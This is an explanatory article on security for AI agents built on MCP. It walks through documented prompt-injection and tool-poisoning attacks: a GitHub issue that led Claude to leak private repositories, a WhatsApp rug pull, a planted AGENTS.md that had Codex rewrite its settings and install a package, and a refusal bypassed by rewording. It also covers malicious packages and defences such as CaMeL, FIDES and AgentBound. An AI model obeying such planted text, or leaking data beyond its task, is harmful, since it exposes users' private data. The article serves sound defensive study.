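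Old servers will also remain in use for some time, as the sample by Wang and colleagues suggests. The maintainers removed sessions without a transition period, so servers that depend on sessions have to stay on an earlier version of the protocol until their developers rewrite them. Operators of old servers that issue session IDs have to check who is presenting each ID, just as they would with handles.

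Developers would be easier to rely on if shared software could do the checking for them. The new revision helps a little by requiring clients to put the tool's name in a header. A gateway, a service in front of tool servers that checks and routes calls, can therefore block or limit a tool without reading the rest of the request. But the protocol does not define handles, so a gateway or software kit treats `rb_7Kq2xV` like any other string, and nothing marks it as Dana's. Alexander left such a mark out to keep the change small, but suggests that a later proposal could add it.

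## The GitHub server and the text of a public issue

An agent can leak private data even when the server identifies the caller and correctly enforces their permissions. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub hosts code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can normally open an issue on a public repository, usually to report a bug, and anyone can read its pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

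### From an issue to a pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with one public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones. The owner had connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's server.

The attacker opened an issue on the Pacman repository with a prompt injection in its text. The injection had no effect until the owner asked the agent to look through the open issues. The agent fetched them and followed the injected instructions. It read material from the private repositories, then opened a pull request in the public one that revealed details of the private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

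Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the owner had a chance to stop this. But the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow" instead, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

### Three permitted calls

The server was genuine and the token was valid. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code, and nobody had altered its tool descriptions, as happens in some other attacks. The agent made three kinds of call:

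| Call | Why the server allowed it |
|---|---|
| Read the issues in the public repository | Anyone may read them |
| Read material in the private repositories | The owner may read it |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | The owner may propose changes there |

Refusing any one of these calls would get in the way of ordinary work. The harm came from the combination, since the third call published what the second had read. A permission check decides whether a caller may take one action on one repository, and each of these actions was allowed. To catch the leak, the server would have needed a record that the pull request's text came from a private repository, and the call didn't include that information.

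The agent was a confused deputy for an attacker who had no right to read the private repositories.

### What fixing each cause would achieve

The leak had two causes. First, the agent could reach the private data because it worked through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. Its token covered every repository the user could open, although the task concerned only one. Second, the model couldn't distinguish the text of an issue from its user's instructions.

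GitHub offers tokens that cover only chosen repositories. If the owner had made only this change, using a token for the Pacman repository alone, the attacker could still have taken control of the agent through the planted issue, but the agent couldn't have read anything private on GitHub. The attacker could still have used the agent to damage the public repository, for example by closing genuine bug reports.

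Narrow tokens are inconvenient for someone who works on the game in the morning and a private project in the afternoon. Invariant Labs therefore suggests letting the agent work in any repository, but only one per session, with software outside the model enforcing the rule. Once the agent had read the public issues, the rule would have blocked its calls to the private repositories. The company was promoting its own product for enforcing such rules, but the reasoning holds for any software that can inspect all the calls in a session. The rule blocks legitimate tasks that involve two repositories. And because it covers only repository tools, an agent that can read web pages and send email could still leak the repository it is working in.

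Fixing only the model, so that it never mistook an issue for an instruction, would have stopped the attack, but nobody has built a model this reliable. Claude 4 Opus was a recent model with extensive safety training, yet Invariant Labs misled it with "relatively simplistic" injections. Many ready-made detectors also missed the attack.

Even with a perfect model of this kind, the agent could still publish private data by mistake. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports a large case that involved no attacker. The research company Glow Labs found internal images from more than 300 organizations in over 900 repositories. Developers had asked coding agents to prove that user interface changes worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through the browser, and these agents work from the command line, so some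 posted the screenshots in public repositories instead. At one manufacturer, an agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted pictures of a utility company's billing records.

The developers had wanted the screenshots but did not want them published. A credential that couldn't create or write to public repositories would have prevented their publication this way. Microsoft's rule of thumb, which covers both cases, is that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through a model's mistake or a prompt injection.

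### The rule against combining three conditions

No one can yet fix the model, so the usual advice is to limit which capabilities an agent combines. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the best-known version in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warned against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can plant text that leads such an agent to fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

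GitHub's server provided all three by itself. In other setups, an email server might supply the private data, a web search tool the untrusted text, and a third tool a way to send a request to any address. Willison argues that MCP encourages people to mix tools like this, and that the tools' vendors can't protect them from the result. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording an injection until it gets through.

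Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers attacks that make an agent delete files or make a payment. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision through human approval of actions or another reliable check.

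The owner of the Pacman repository could have followed this rule in several ways. The agent could have read only issues from trusted people, read everyone's issues with a token that covered only the public repository, or read everything and waited for the owner's approval before publishing anything. Meta also allows an agent's configuration to change in some ways during a session. For example, an agent might research a question on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Text planted on a web page could still influence the agent, but it couldn't send out what it read.

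An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' issues and can edit a public repository might close every bug report there, even without access to anything private. Meta warns that the rule doesn't replace least privilege, and that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

The main objection is that many useful tasks need all three properties. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, notes that companies already run agents that combine them. An email assistant is a hard case because it reads a private inbox, takes in messages from strangers, and sends replies. Meta concedes that some uses people want don't fit the rule well, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

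The objection is weaker for much of the work on GitHub. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports has to read text from strangers and post public labels or comments, but it seldom needs access to a private repository. If it has that access, often somebody gave it a broader token than the job required.

### What GitHub changed in its server

Invariant Labs wrote that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by changing the server. That is true of the problem in general, but GitHub has since added server settings that would have stopped this demonstration.

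The first change came in August 2025, when the remote server began to scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, meaning keys, tokens and other credentials. GitHub (2025) stated that the scan would not stop leaks of other data, so the owner's salary and moving plans would still have leaked. The scan remains on by default, according to GitHub, though users may be able to bypass a block.

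In December 2025, GitHub added a lockdown mode to the server that hides text in public repositories when the author lacks push access (the right to change the code). The attacker in the demonstration was an outsider, so with this mode on, the server would have returned an error instead of the planted issue, but users have to turn it on themselves. In the same release, GitHub (2025) introduced a filter that is on by default and removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. The filter doesn't remove injections written in visible text.

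Lockdown mode later turned out to have its own flaw, which OSV's *GO-2026-5779* (2026) lists under a July date. When several people shared one copy of the server, it could store one person's view of a repository and apply it to someone else without checking whose it was. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server could then treat a stranger's text as safe and pass it to the model.

The mode also conflicts with some of the agent's most useful work. An agent can't detect spam, for example, if the server hides everything that strangers write. GitHub says developers can safely turn the mode off for jobs such as sorting issues and detecting spam, as long as the workflow has suitable safety controls.

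Users can also restrict the server's tools. A read-only mode removes every tool that writes to GitHub, so the agent can't publish anything through that server. But by default, the June 2026 version still offers tools for repositories, issues and pull requests, the same combination the demonstration used. GitHub (2026) advises users to grant only necessary permissions and to use separate tokens for different projects, so the most effective protection depends on users.

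### The same leak in GitHub's automated workflows

In July 2026 researchers found a similar flow in another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows. It runs coding agents automatically in response to repository events, such as a new issue, so there may be no user watching. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had already warned in March that an agent under the influence of a prompt injection could publish secrets in issues, pull requests and comments. As a first defense, GitHub placed the agent in an isolated container behind a firewall and routed its tool calls through a gateway.

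In *GitLost*, Sasi Levi of the security company Noma Labs describes a test of a workflow that ran an AI agent when someone assigned a GitHub issue. The agent read the issue's title and text, could post a public comment in reply, and had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers planted a request in a public issue, and the agent posted the contents of a file from a private repository in a public comment. The attacker needed no access to the organization beyond the ability to open an issue.

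Noma Labs used its own repositories, so the test doesn't show how many organizations had such a workflow. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to excessive permissions and a failed safeguard. The model first refused the planted request but complied when the researchers reworded it, which supports Willison's doubts about defenses that stop most attempts.

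The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix. This fairly describes the model's confusion, but the leak was preventable because the agent could not have disclosed the private repository's contents without read access to it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma's advice includes giving agents minimal permissions and restricting what they can post publicly. Noma had also proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when The Next Web published its article.

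GitHub has a filter for these workflows that resembles lockdown mode but distinguishes more levels of trust. The gateway checks who wrote each item and whether a maintainer has accepted it, and removes items below a chosen level before the agent sees them. In public repositories, the default level lets through content from owners, members and collaborators, along with changes that maintainers have merged. It should withhold a stranger's issue like the one in Noma's test. But a workflow that sorts bug reports from the public has to read such issues, so its developer must lower the level.

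The filter also does little to protect private data. Unless the developer names particular repositories, GitHub applies the policy to every repository the token can reach, and it treats everything in a private repository as trusted. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, acknowledges that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The system labels data from private repositories and tracks where it goes, but doesn't yet block its release to the public. GitHub has also begun to add such labels to its MCP server's results. In gokhanarkan's proposed change to issue searches, the server sends them only in its early-access mode.

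Agentic Workflows became generally available on October 28, 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. By default, the agent has read-only access, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (InfoQ, 2026) notes that these protections don't cover workflows whose developers give the agent direct write access or add custom jobs. Read-only access wouldn't have protected Noma's private file, because the agent only needed to read the file and post a comment that its workflow allowed.

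## Malicious servers and altered tool descriptions

The GitHub attack came through a stranger's text, and the server was not malicious. But an attacker may control the server. The attacker's tool descriptions then reach the model, and if the server is local, the attacker's code also runs on the user's machine.

### One text for two readers

Developers read a tool description to decide whether to connect the server, and the model uses the same text to determine when and how to call the tool. Legitimate descriptions therefore often contain instructions, such as "look up the order before you issue a refund", so a host can't simply delete every sentence that tells the model what to do.

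Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide malicious instructions in a tool's description. The instructions can concern a different tool from the one described. Suppose Dana's agent connects to the shop's refund server and to a free parcel tracker. The model reads both servers' descriptions together, so the tracker's author can add a sentence about how to issue refunds. The refund server doesn't receive that sentence, only the resulting call, which is well-formed and carries Dana's token.

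Approval at installation covers only the tool descriptions that the server supplied at the time. The client requests the list of tools again on later connections, and the server can return different descriptions. Servers need to be able to change them because honest developers also add tools and correct their documentation. Invariant Labs calls a malicious change a "rug pull". In April 2025, it noted that some clients showed users the initial description but did not tell them when it changed.

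### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to two servers. One, a trusted server, let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a random fact of the day.

The fact tool's description was harmless when the user approved the tool. From the server's second launch, the description included instructions for the model to handle outgoing WhatsApp messages differently. The agent's next message went to the researchers' number, along with the chat history the agent had already read.

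The agent never had to call the fact tool, so a log of calls to the malicious server could have been empty. The WhatsApp server carried out a permitted action on the user's own account. The code editor Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but its dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting, with the rest of the text out of view. Invariant Labs points out that isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped, because the attack only required the model to follow the server's instructions.

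The researchers then repeated the attack without a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing planted instructions, much like the issue in the GitHub demonstration, and the agent leaked the user's contacts, though this attack took more work. The researchers suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, partly because of their training. If so, running a server gives an attacker an advantage over just sending a message, but two experiments with different wording are weak evidence for this.

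### The planted file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents also take instructions from files. Many look in their working folder for AGENTS.md, a file developers use to set out a project's rules. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder that looked like ordinary engineering notes. OpenAI's coding agent Codex followed it and tried to install a known malicious package, which Forever's software blocked.

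Nobody found out how the file got there. Forever showed that a web page could have put it there, since a page can save a file to Downloads without a click. Operating systems won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but this protection doesn't cover plain text.

The file made Codex change its own settings before it installed anything. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, explains that the new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command in any project. The researchers wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code. It presented an attacker's server as a company gateway and asked the agent to send its model requests through it. Each request carries the user's login token, so the attacker would receive the token too. Unlike a malicious tool server,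 which sits between the agent and a downstream system, this server sits between the agent and its model.

Markovic notes that Codex ignores instruction files in untrusted folders but treats Downloads as trusted once the user has worked there. This is the same problem as approval at installation. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes it in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, where approving a folder also approves every later change to its files, whoever makes it. Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports.

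Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents follow instruction files by design. But the vendors could change the design so that an agent asks again when an instruction file is new or different, or refuses to treat Downloads as a trusted folder.

### How often agents follow such text

Invariant Labs showed that the WhatsApp attack could work, but gave no success rate. Tests in 2026 measured how often agents obey other kinds of text they are meant to trust.

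In Forever's tests, Codex ran the planted package in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Claude Code followed the instructions in its file about half the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the files contained different instructions, but the researchers found Claude much harder to fool.

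In August 2026, Yang and colleagues reported results from a larger test, which used 2,826 malicious skill files. Skill files contain instructions for an agent on how to do a particular kind of task. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), the attacks succeeded 95.5 to 96.1 percent of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6 to 74.0 percent on Qwen Code.

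Rates for tool descriptions may well be lower, because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill file, while a description only explains a tool. Length also seems to help the attacker. Markovic reports that Codex refuses a short request to install a package, whereas the planted file buried its request in 13 kilobytes of dull guidelines. But users increasingly get skill files and tool descriptions together. Agent Plugins 1.0, a format that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and two other companies published in August 2026, packages skills and MCP server settings together.

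### The postmark-mcp package

A malicious server can also do harm through its own code, without manipulating the model. In September 2025 the security company Koi found a backdoor in postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Someone had copied the code of Postmark's real server and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Nothing else changed in that version, and emails still went out as requested, so the model had no sign that anything was wrong.

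Postmark said that it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident.

Postmark's name probably did more to attract users than the package's 15 clean versions, which Koi credits with building trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17, which left little time to earn a reputation. Koi's estimate of about 300 affected organizations is a guess. Koi assumes 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use, while Paubox gives a total of 1,643 downloads.

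The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it, but this did not affect copies people had already installed. Other impostors have followed, including a package listed in OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. It ran its malicious code during installation, before any agent had connected to it.

### The dispute over starting local servers

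To start a local server, a client runs a command from its settings. MCP's official software kits pass any such command to the operating system without checking it, and the command runs even if it doesn't start an MCP server. Anyone who can change that setting can therefore run any program on the machine. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a critical flaw in the kits.

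Running commands from the MCP settings gives nobody new powers if only the user can change those settings, because the user can already run programs. OX's attacks depended on an outsider being able to change them. Several AI applications let people configure servers through a web page, and some operators had put that page on the open internet. In the code editor Windsurf, text planted on a website could lead the assistant to add a command to the editor's MCP settings. TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that Windsurf then ran the command without asking the developer.

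OX counted more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total". The second number is an upper limit for machines at risk and doesn't measure how many have been attacked. OX says it ran commands on six live production platforms. The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report* says the researchers took over thousands of public servers, but OX's own summary doesn't claim this.

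Anthropic told OX that the behavior was expected and declined to change it. According to flyingpenguin, quoting OX's report, Anthropic wrote that "this design does represent a secure default". LangChain, whose software many agent developers use, said that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. Anthropic later revised its security guidance to recommend caution with this kind of server, as SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports, but did not change the code. In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to find and fix the same problem separately.

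Anthropic has a point, since software that launches other programs has to run commands, and a developer whose application lets strangers choose the command has made a mistake. OX's better argument is that a fix would do the most good in the official kits, because a safer default there would reach every product built on them.

It is less clear what that default should be. OX proposed a list of permitted commands, but Flowise, a tool for building agents, already had one, and OX bypassed it through an option of a permitted program. A list in the official kits could fail the same way. OX also proposed that clients run only commands declared in advance in a manifest. This looks stronger if the manifest specifies each command's options as well as the program's name. Neither proposal would have stopped postmark-mcp, because its users installed it on purpose.

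### Registries, signatures and pinned versions

A registry can check that a publisher has a right to the name it uses, which would have kept the false Postmark server out. Many registries check little. When OX submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 registries, nine accepted it. SecurityWeek notes that GitHub was an exception.

A digital signature shows that a description or package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. A client that had Postmark's public key could have detected the impostor. But a signature doesn't make text harmless, and the developer of the fact-of-the-day server could have signed both versions of its description.

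Pinning detects changes to a tool description after the user has approved it. The client stores a hash of the approved description and asks for approval again if a later one doesn't match. This would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but not a description that was malicious from the start. It wouldn't have caught postmark-mcp either, because the change was in the code. Users of a local server can also pin the package to a reviewed version. This isn't possible with a remote server, since the operator can change the code without the client's knowledge.

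Pinning also depends on software that checks the pin. In August, Red Hat (2026) warned that Claude Code plug-ins had no version pinning and no content hash, so reinstalling one fetched whatever was then on its developer's default branch. Some marketplaces did pin plug-ins to a reviewed version, but *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never verified that the files they got matched it.

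### How AgentBound confines a local server

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever its author intended. MCP's guidance on local servers calls for sandboxing as well as explicit consent, according to Cantina, but the protocol doesn't provide a sandbox. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, built one that runs existing servers without changes to their code. They took the idea from Android, where an app must declare what it uses, such as the camera, and the phone blocks anything undeclared.

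In AgentBound, each server has a manifest, a short file that describes the server's purpose and lists the capabilities it needs. Suppose Dana installs a local server that reads suppliers' invoices and compares them with the prices on one supplier's website. Its manifest lists `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.network.client`, which stand for reading files and making outgoing connections. These categories are general, so when the server first starts, Dana limits them to read-only access to her invoices folder and connections to the supplier's site.

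AgentBound then starts the server inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules. The invoices folder is the only one of Dana's folders in the container, and a firewall blocks every address except the supplier's. The container also excludes environment variables, which often hold API keys. AgentBound halts the server if somebody tries to grant it a permission that its manifest doesn't cover.

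The specific permissions matter more than the manifest's categories. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 of the most popular MCP servers and found that 83.1 percent needed outgoing connections and 74.1 percent needed to read files. At least 57 percent therefore need both. A server with unrestricted use of both could steal any file the user can open.

GPT-5 mini read each server's code and documentation and wrote five drafts of the manifest, which GPT-5 merged into one. The researchers did this twice, once with their own list of capabilities and once with Android's. The two runs cost a total of $99.25 in API fees.

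The paper reports two checks of the generated manifests. First, the researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, almost three quarters of whom never replied. The headline accuracy of 80.9 percent is based on only 21 verdicts, 17 acceptances and four rejections. Second, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones, capability by capability. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 decisions, or 96.4 percent, but this figure is inflated by easy decisions, such as whether a server uses a camera or a microphone, which few do. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. Most of the differences were capabilities that the model had left out, which would break a feature of the server but not expose the user.

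To test AgentBound's sandbox, the researchers wrote a server that steals an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. The theft succeeded without AgentBound. When the sandbox blocked network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When it also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key.

In tests on 14 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight and failed in five. The last server combined several attacks, and AgentBound could stop some of them. The attacks it stopped included secret connections to a different address and poisoned tool descriptions that led to forbidden file access. AgentBound slowed the servers only slightly, adding between about 90 and 430 milliseconds at startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to each later operation.

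One of the failures involved a server that was supposed to provide the time. Its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool, much as in the WhatsApp demonstration. AgentBound did not block the transfer because it was a permitted action. It almost certainly would not have blocked postmark-mcp either, since the blind copy only added a recipient to an ordinary request to Postmark.

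AgentBound does not close the network until it has downloaded and installed the server's package. A package that acts during installation, like the false Postgres server, would run inside the container but could still send out whatever it found there. An attacker who can exploit a flaw in Docker could also escape the container.

The researchers want developers to distribute manifests with their servers, so a malicious developer would write the manifest for a malicious server. Dana could still refuse a request that looked excessive, such as one for an invoice reader to access her whole disk. In the tests, the researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves and one researcher gave the consent, so the results don't show how well someone like Dana would judge these requests.

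## An experiment in fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

A sandbox like AgentBound can't detect whether a permitted call came from the user's request or from planted text, and GitHub's server couldn't detect that a pull request contained private data. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), records where each piece of data came from. The researchers assume that planted text will sometimes change a model's behavior, and they try to limit what the agent can do when that happens.

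### Why a low failure rate is not a boundary

The main alternative is to make models harder to fool. Anthropic publishes measurements of this in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 |
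| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, no safeguards | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's cards are harder to compare. The GPT-5.5 card covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures when attacks came directly in the chat, but more when they came through tools and outside content.

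Even a low rate leaves a problem, because an attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent. All 200 attempts fail with probability 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent.

Real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with 100. The formula predicts 99 percent for 100 attempts. A likely reason for the difference is that the average mixes easy and hard cases. If an attack always worked on one task in a hundred and never on the others, the average would be 1 percent, but an attacker would have to try other tasks to improve the odds, because repeating the attack on the same task would not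 help.

The formula can also be too optimistic for the defender, because attackers learn from their failures, as Noma's researchers did with GitHub's agent. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite work in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed two combined defenses, both based on training the model, with a 100 percent success rate.

A measured rate of zero is reassuring, but the true rate could still be higher. If 1 percent of browser scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would miss all of them about 27 percent of the time.

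### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed splitting the agent into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers are stored in named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

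CaMeL adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. A request goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model writes the whole plan from the user's request, as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from a document, the interpreter gives the document to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as an email address.
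4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Planted text can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model finished the plan before the agent opened the document. This property is called control-flow integrity. Planted text can still make the quarantined model return a wrong value, which the labels and policies handle.

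The "Ca" in CaMeL stands for capabilities, its designers' name for the labels. These differ from Hardy's capabilities, which themselves gave a program access to a file. A CaMeL label only describes a value, and the policy decides what the agent may do with that value.

### Sending the meeting notes to Bob

Suppose Dana types, "Send the meeting notes to Bob. His address is in the contact sheet." The privileged model might write this plan, simplified here and based on an example that Willison gives in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025):

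```python
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
sheet = read_file("contact sheet")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", sheet)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Meeting notes", body=notes)
```

Other people can edit the contact sheet, so the interpreter marks `sheet` as untrusted. It marks `address` as untrusted too, because the address came from the sheet. The subject line is trusted, since the privileged model wrote it from Dana's request alone.

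The last line of the plan triggers the policy for sending email. In simplified form, it resembles a CaMeL rule for changing passwords that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *CaMeLoT*:

```python
if is_trusted(recipient):
    return Allowed()
return Denied("The recipient does not come from the user.")
```

The interpreter holds the email and prompts Dana to approve it, perhaps with "Send the meeting notes to bob@example.com? This address comes from the contact sheet." If someone has replaced Bob's address in the sheet, she has a chance to notice.

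The label doesn't show whether the address is correct, so Dana gets the same question about Bob's real address. She could avoid the question by typing the address herself or listing it as trusted in advance.

Willison's original pattern had no such check. Its plan would correctly have been to send one email containing the notes, but that email could have gone to an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw, and Willison welcomed the correction.

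### How CaMeL performs on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark whose development Debenedetti had also led. It has 97 tasks, set in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, and 629 security test cases. An attack places instructions in data that the agent's tools return, and a program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. By Nikolaou and colleagues' count, CaMeL has policies for 28 tools with side effects and labels the output of 46 tools without side effects.

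The CaMeL paper states that the design "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers support this claim for security, but the agent failed many ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59 but did not stop every attack. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49. Twenty-two of its failures were unrelated to security. In those tasks, the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably do better.

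Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of the policies from that of the two-model design. They ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's policies off and then on:

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
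| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Separating the models had already stopped nearly all the others. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, a plan to summarize recent transactions has no step that sends money.

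These results may overstate how well the separation works by itself, because AgentDojo's attackers mostly try to add actions. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would focus on changing values such as Bob's address, and only the policies can catch those changes.

Two of the attacks that succeeded with policies off show another weakness. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a plan that could carry out whatever tool calls the file requested. Although the plan was fixed in advance, it let the file's author choose the actions.

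CaMeL also uses more computing than an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that, for the median task, the models read 2.82 times as much text and wrote 2.73 times as much, the largest increase among the defenses compared.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A plan written in advance works for "send the notes to Bob" but not for "do whatever is on my to-do list". Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), handles more of these tasks because its main model plans one step at a time. The software shows the model trusted results directly and hides untrusted ones in variables. The model may open a variable, but the software then treats everything the model writes as untrusted and blocks actions with serious consequences.

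FIDES also lets untrusted data influence an agent's actions in a limited way. Suppose Dana wants her agent to create a calendar entry if a new email contains a meeting request. The main model can have a second model read the email and answer only yes or no. That answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy can let the main model act on it. An attacker may still be able to change the answer, but can't make the agent take a different action.

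Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the restricted answers. They also classified the tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads:

| Environment | Tasks completed by an unprotected agent | Tasks completed by FIDES with policies | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
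| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The loss was greatest in banking and Slack, where many tasks depend on the data. But FIDES stopped every attack that its policies were meant to stop, while 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES, but the researchers examined them by hand and judged that none was a real breach. A better model also helped, and FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

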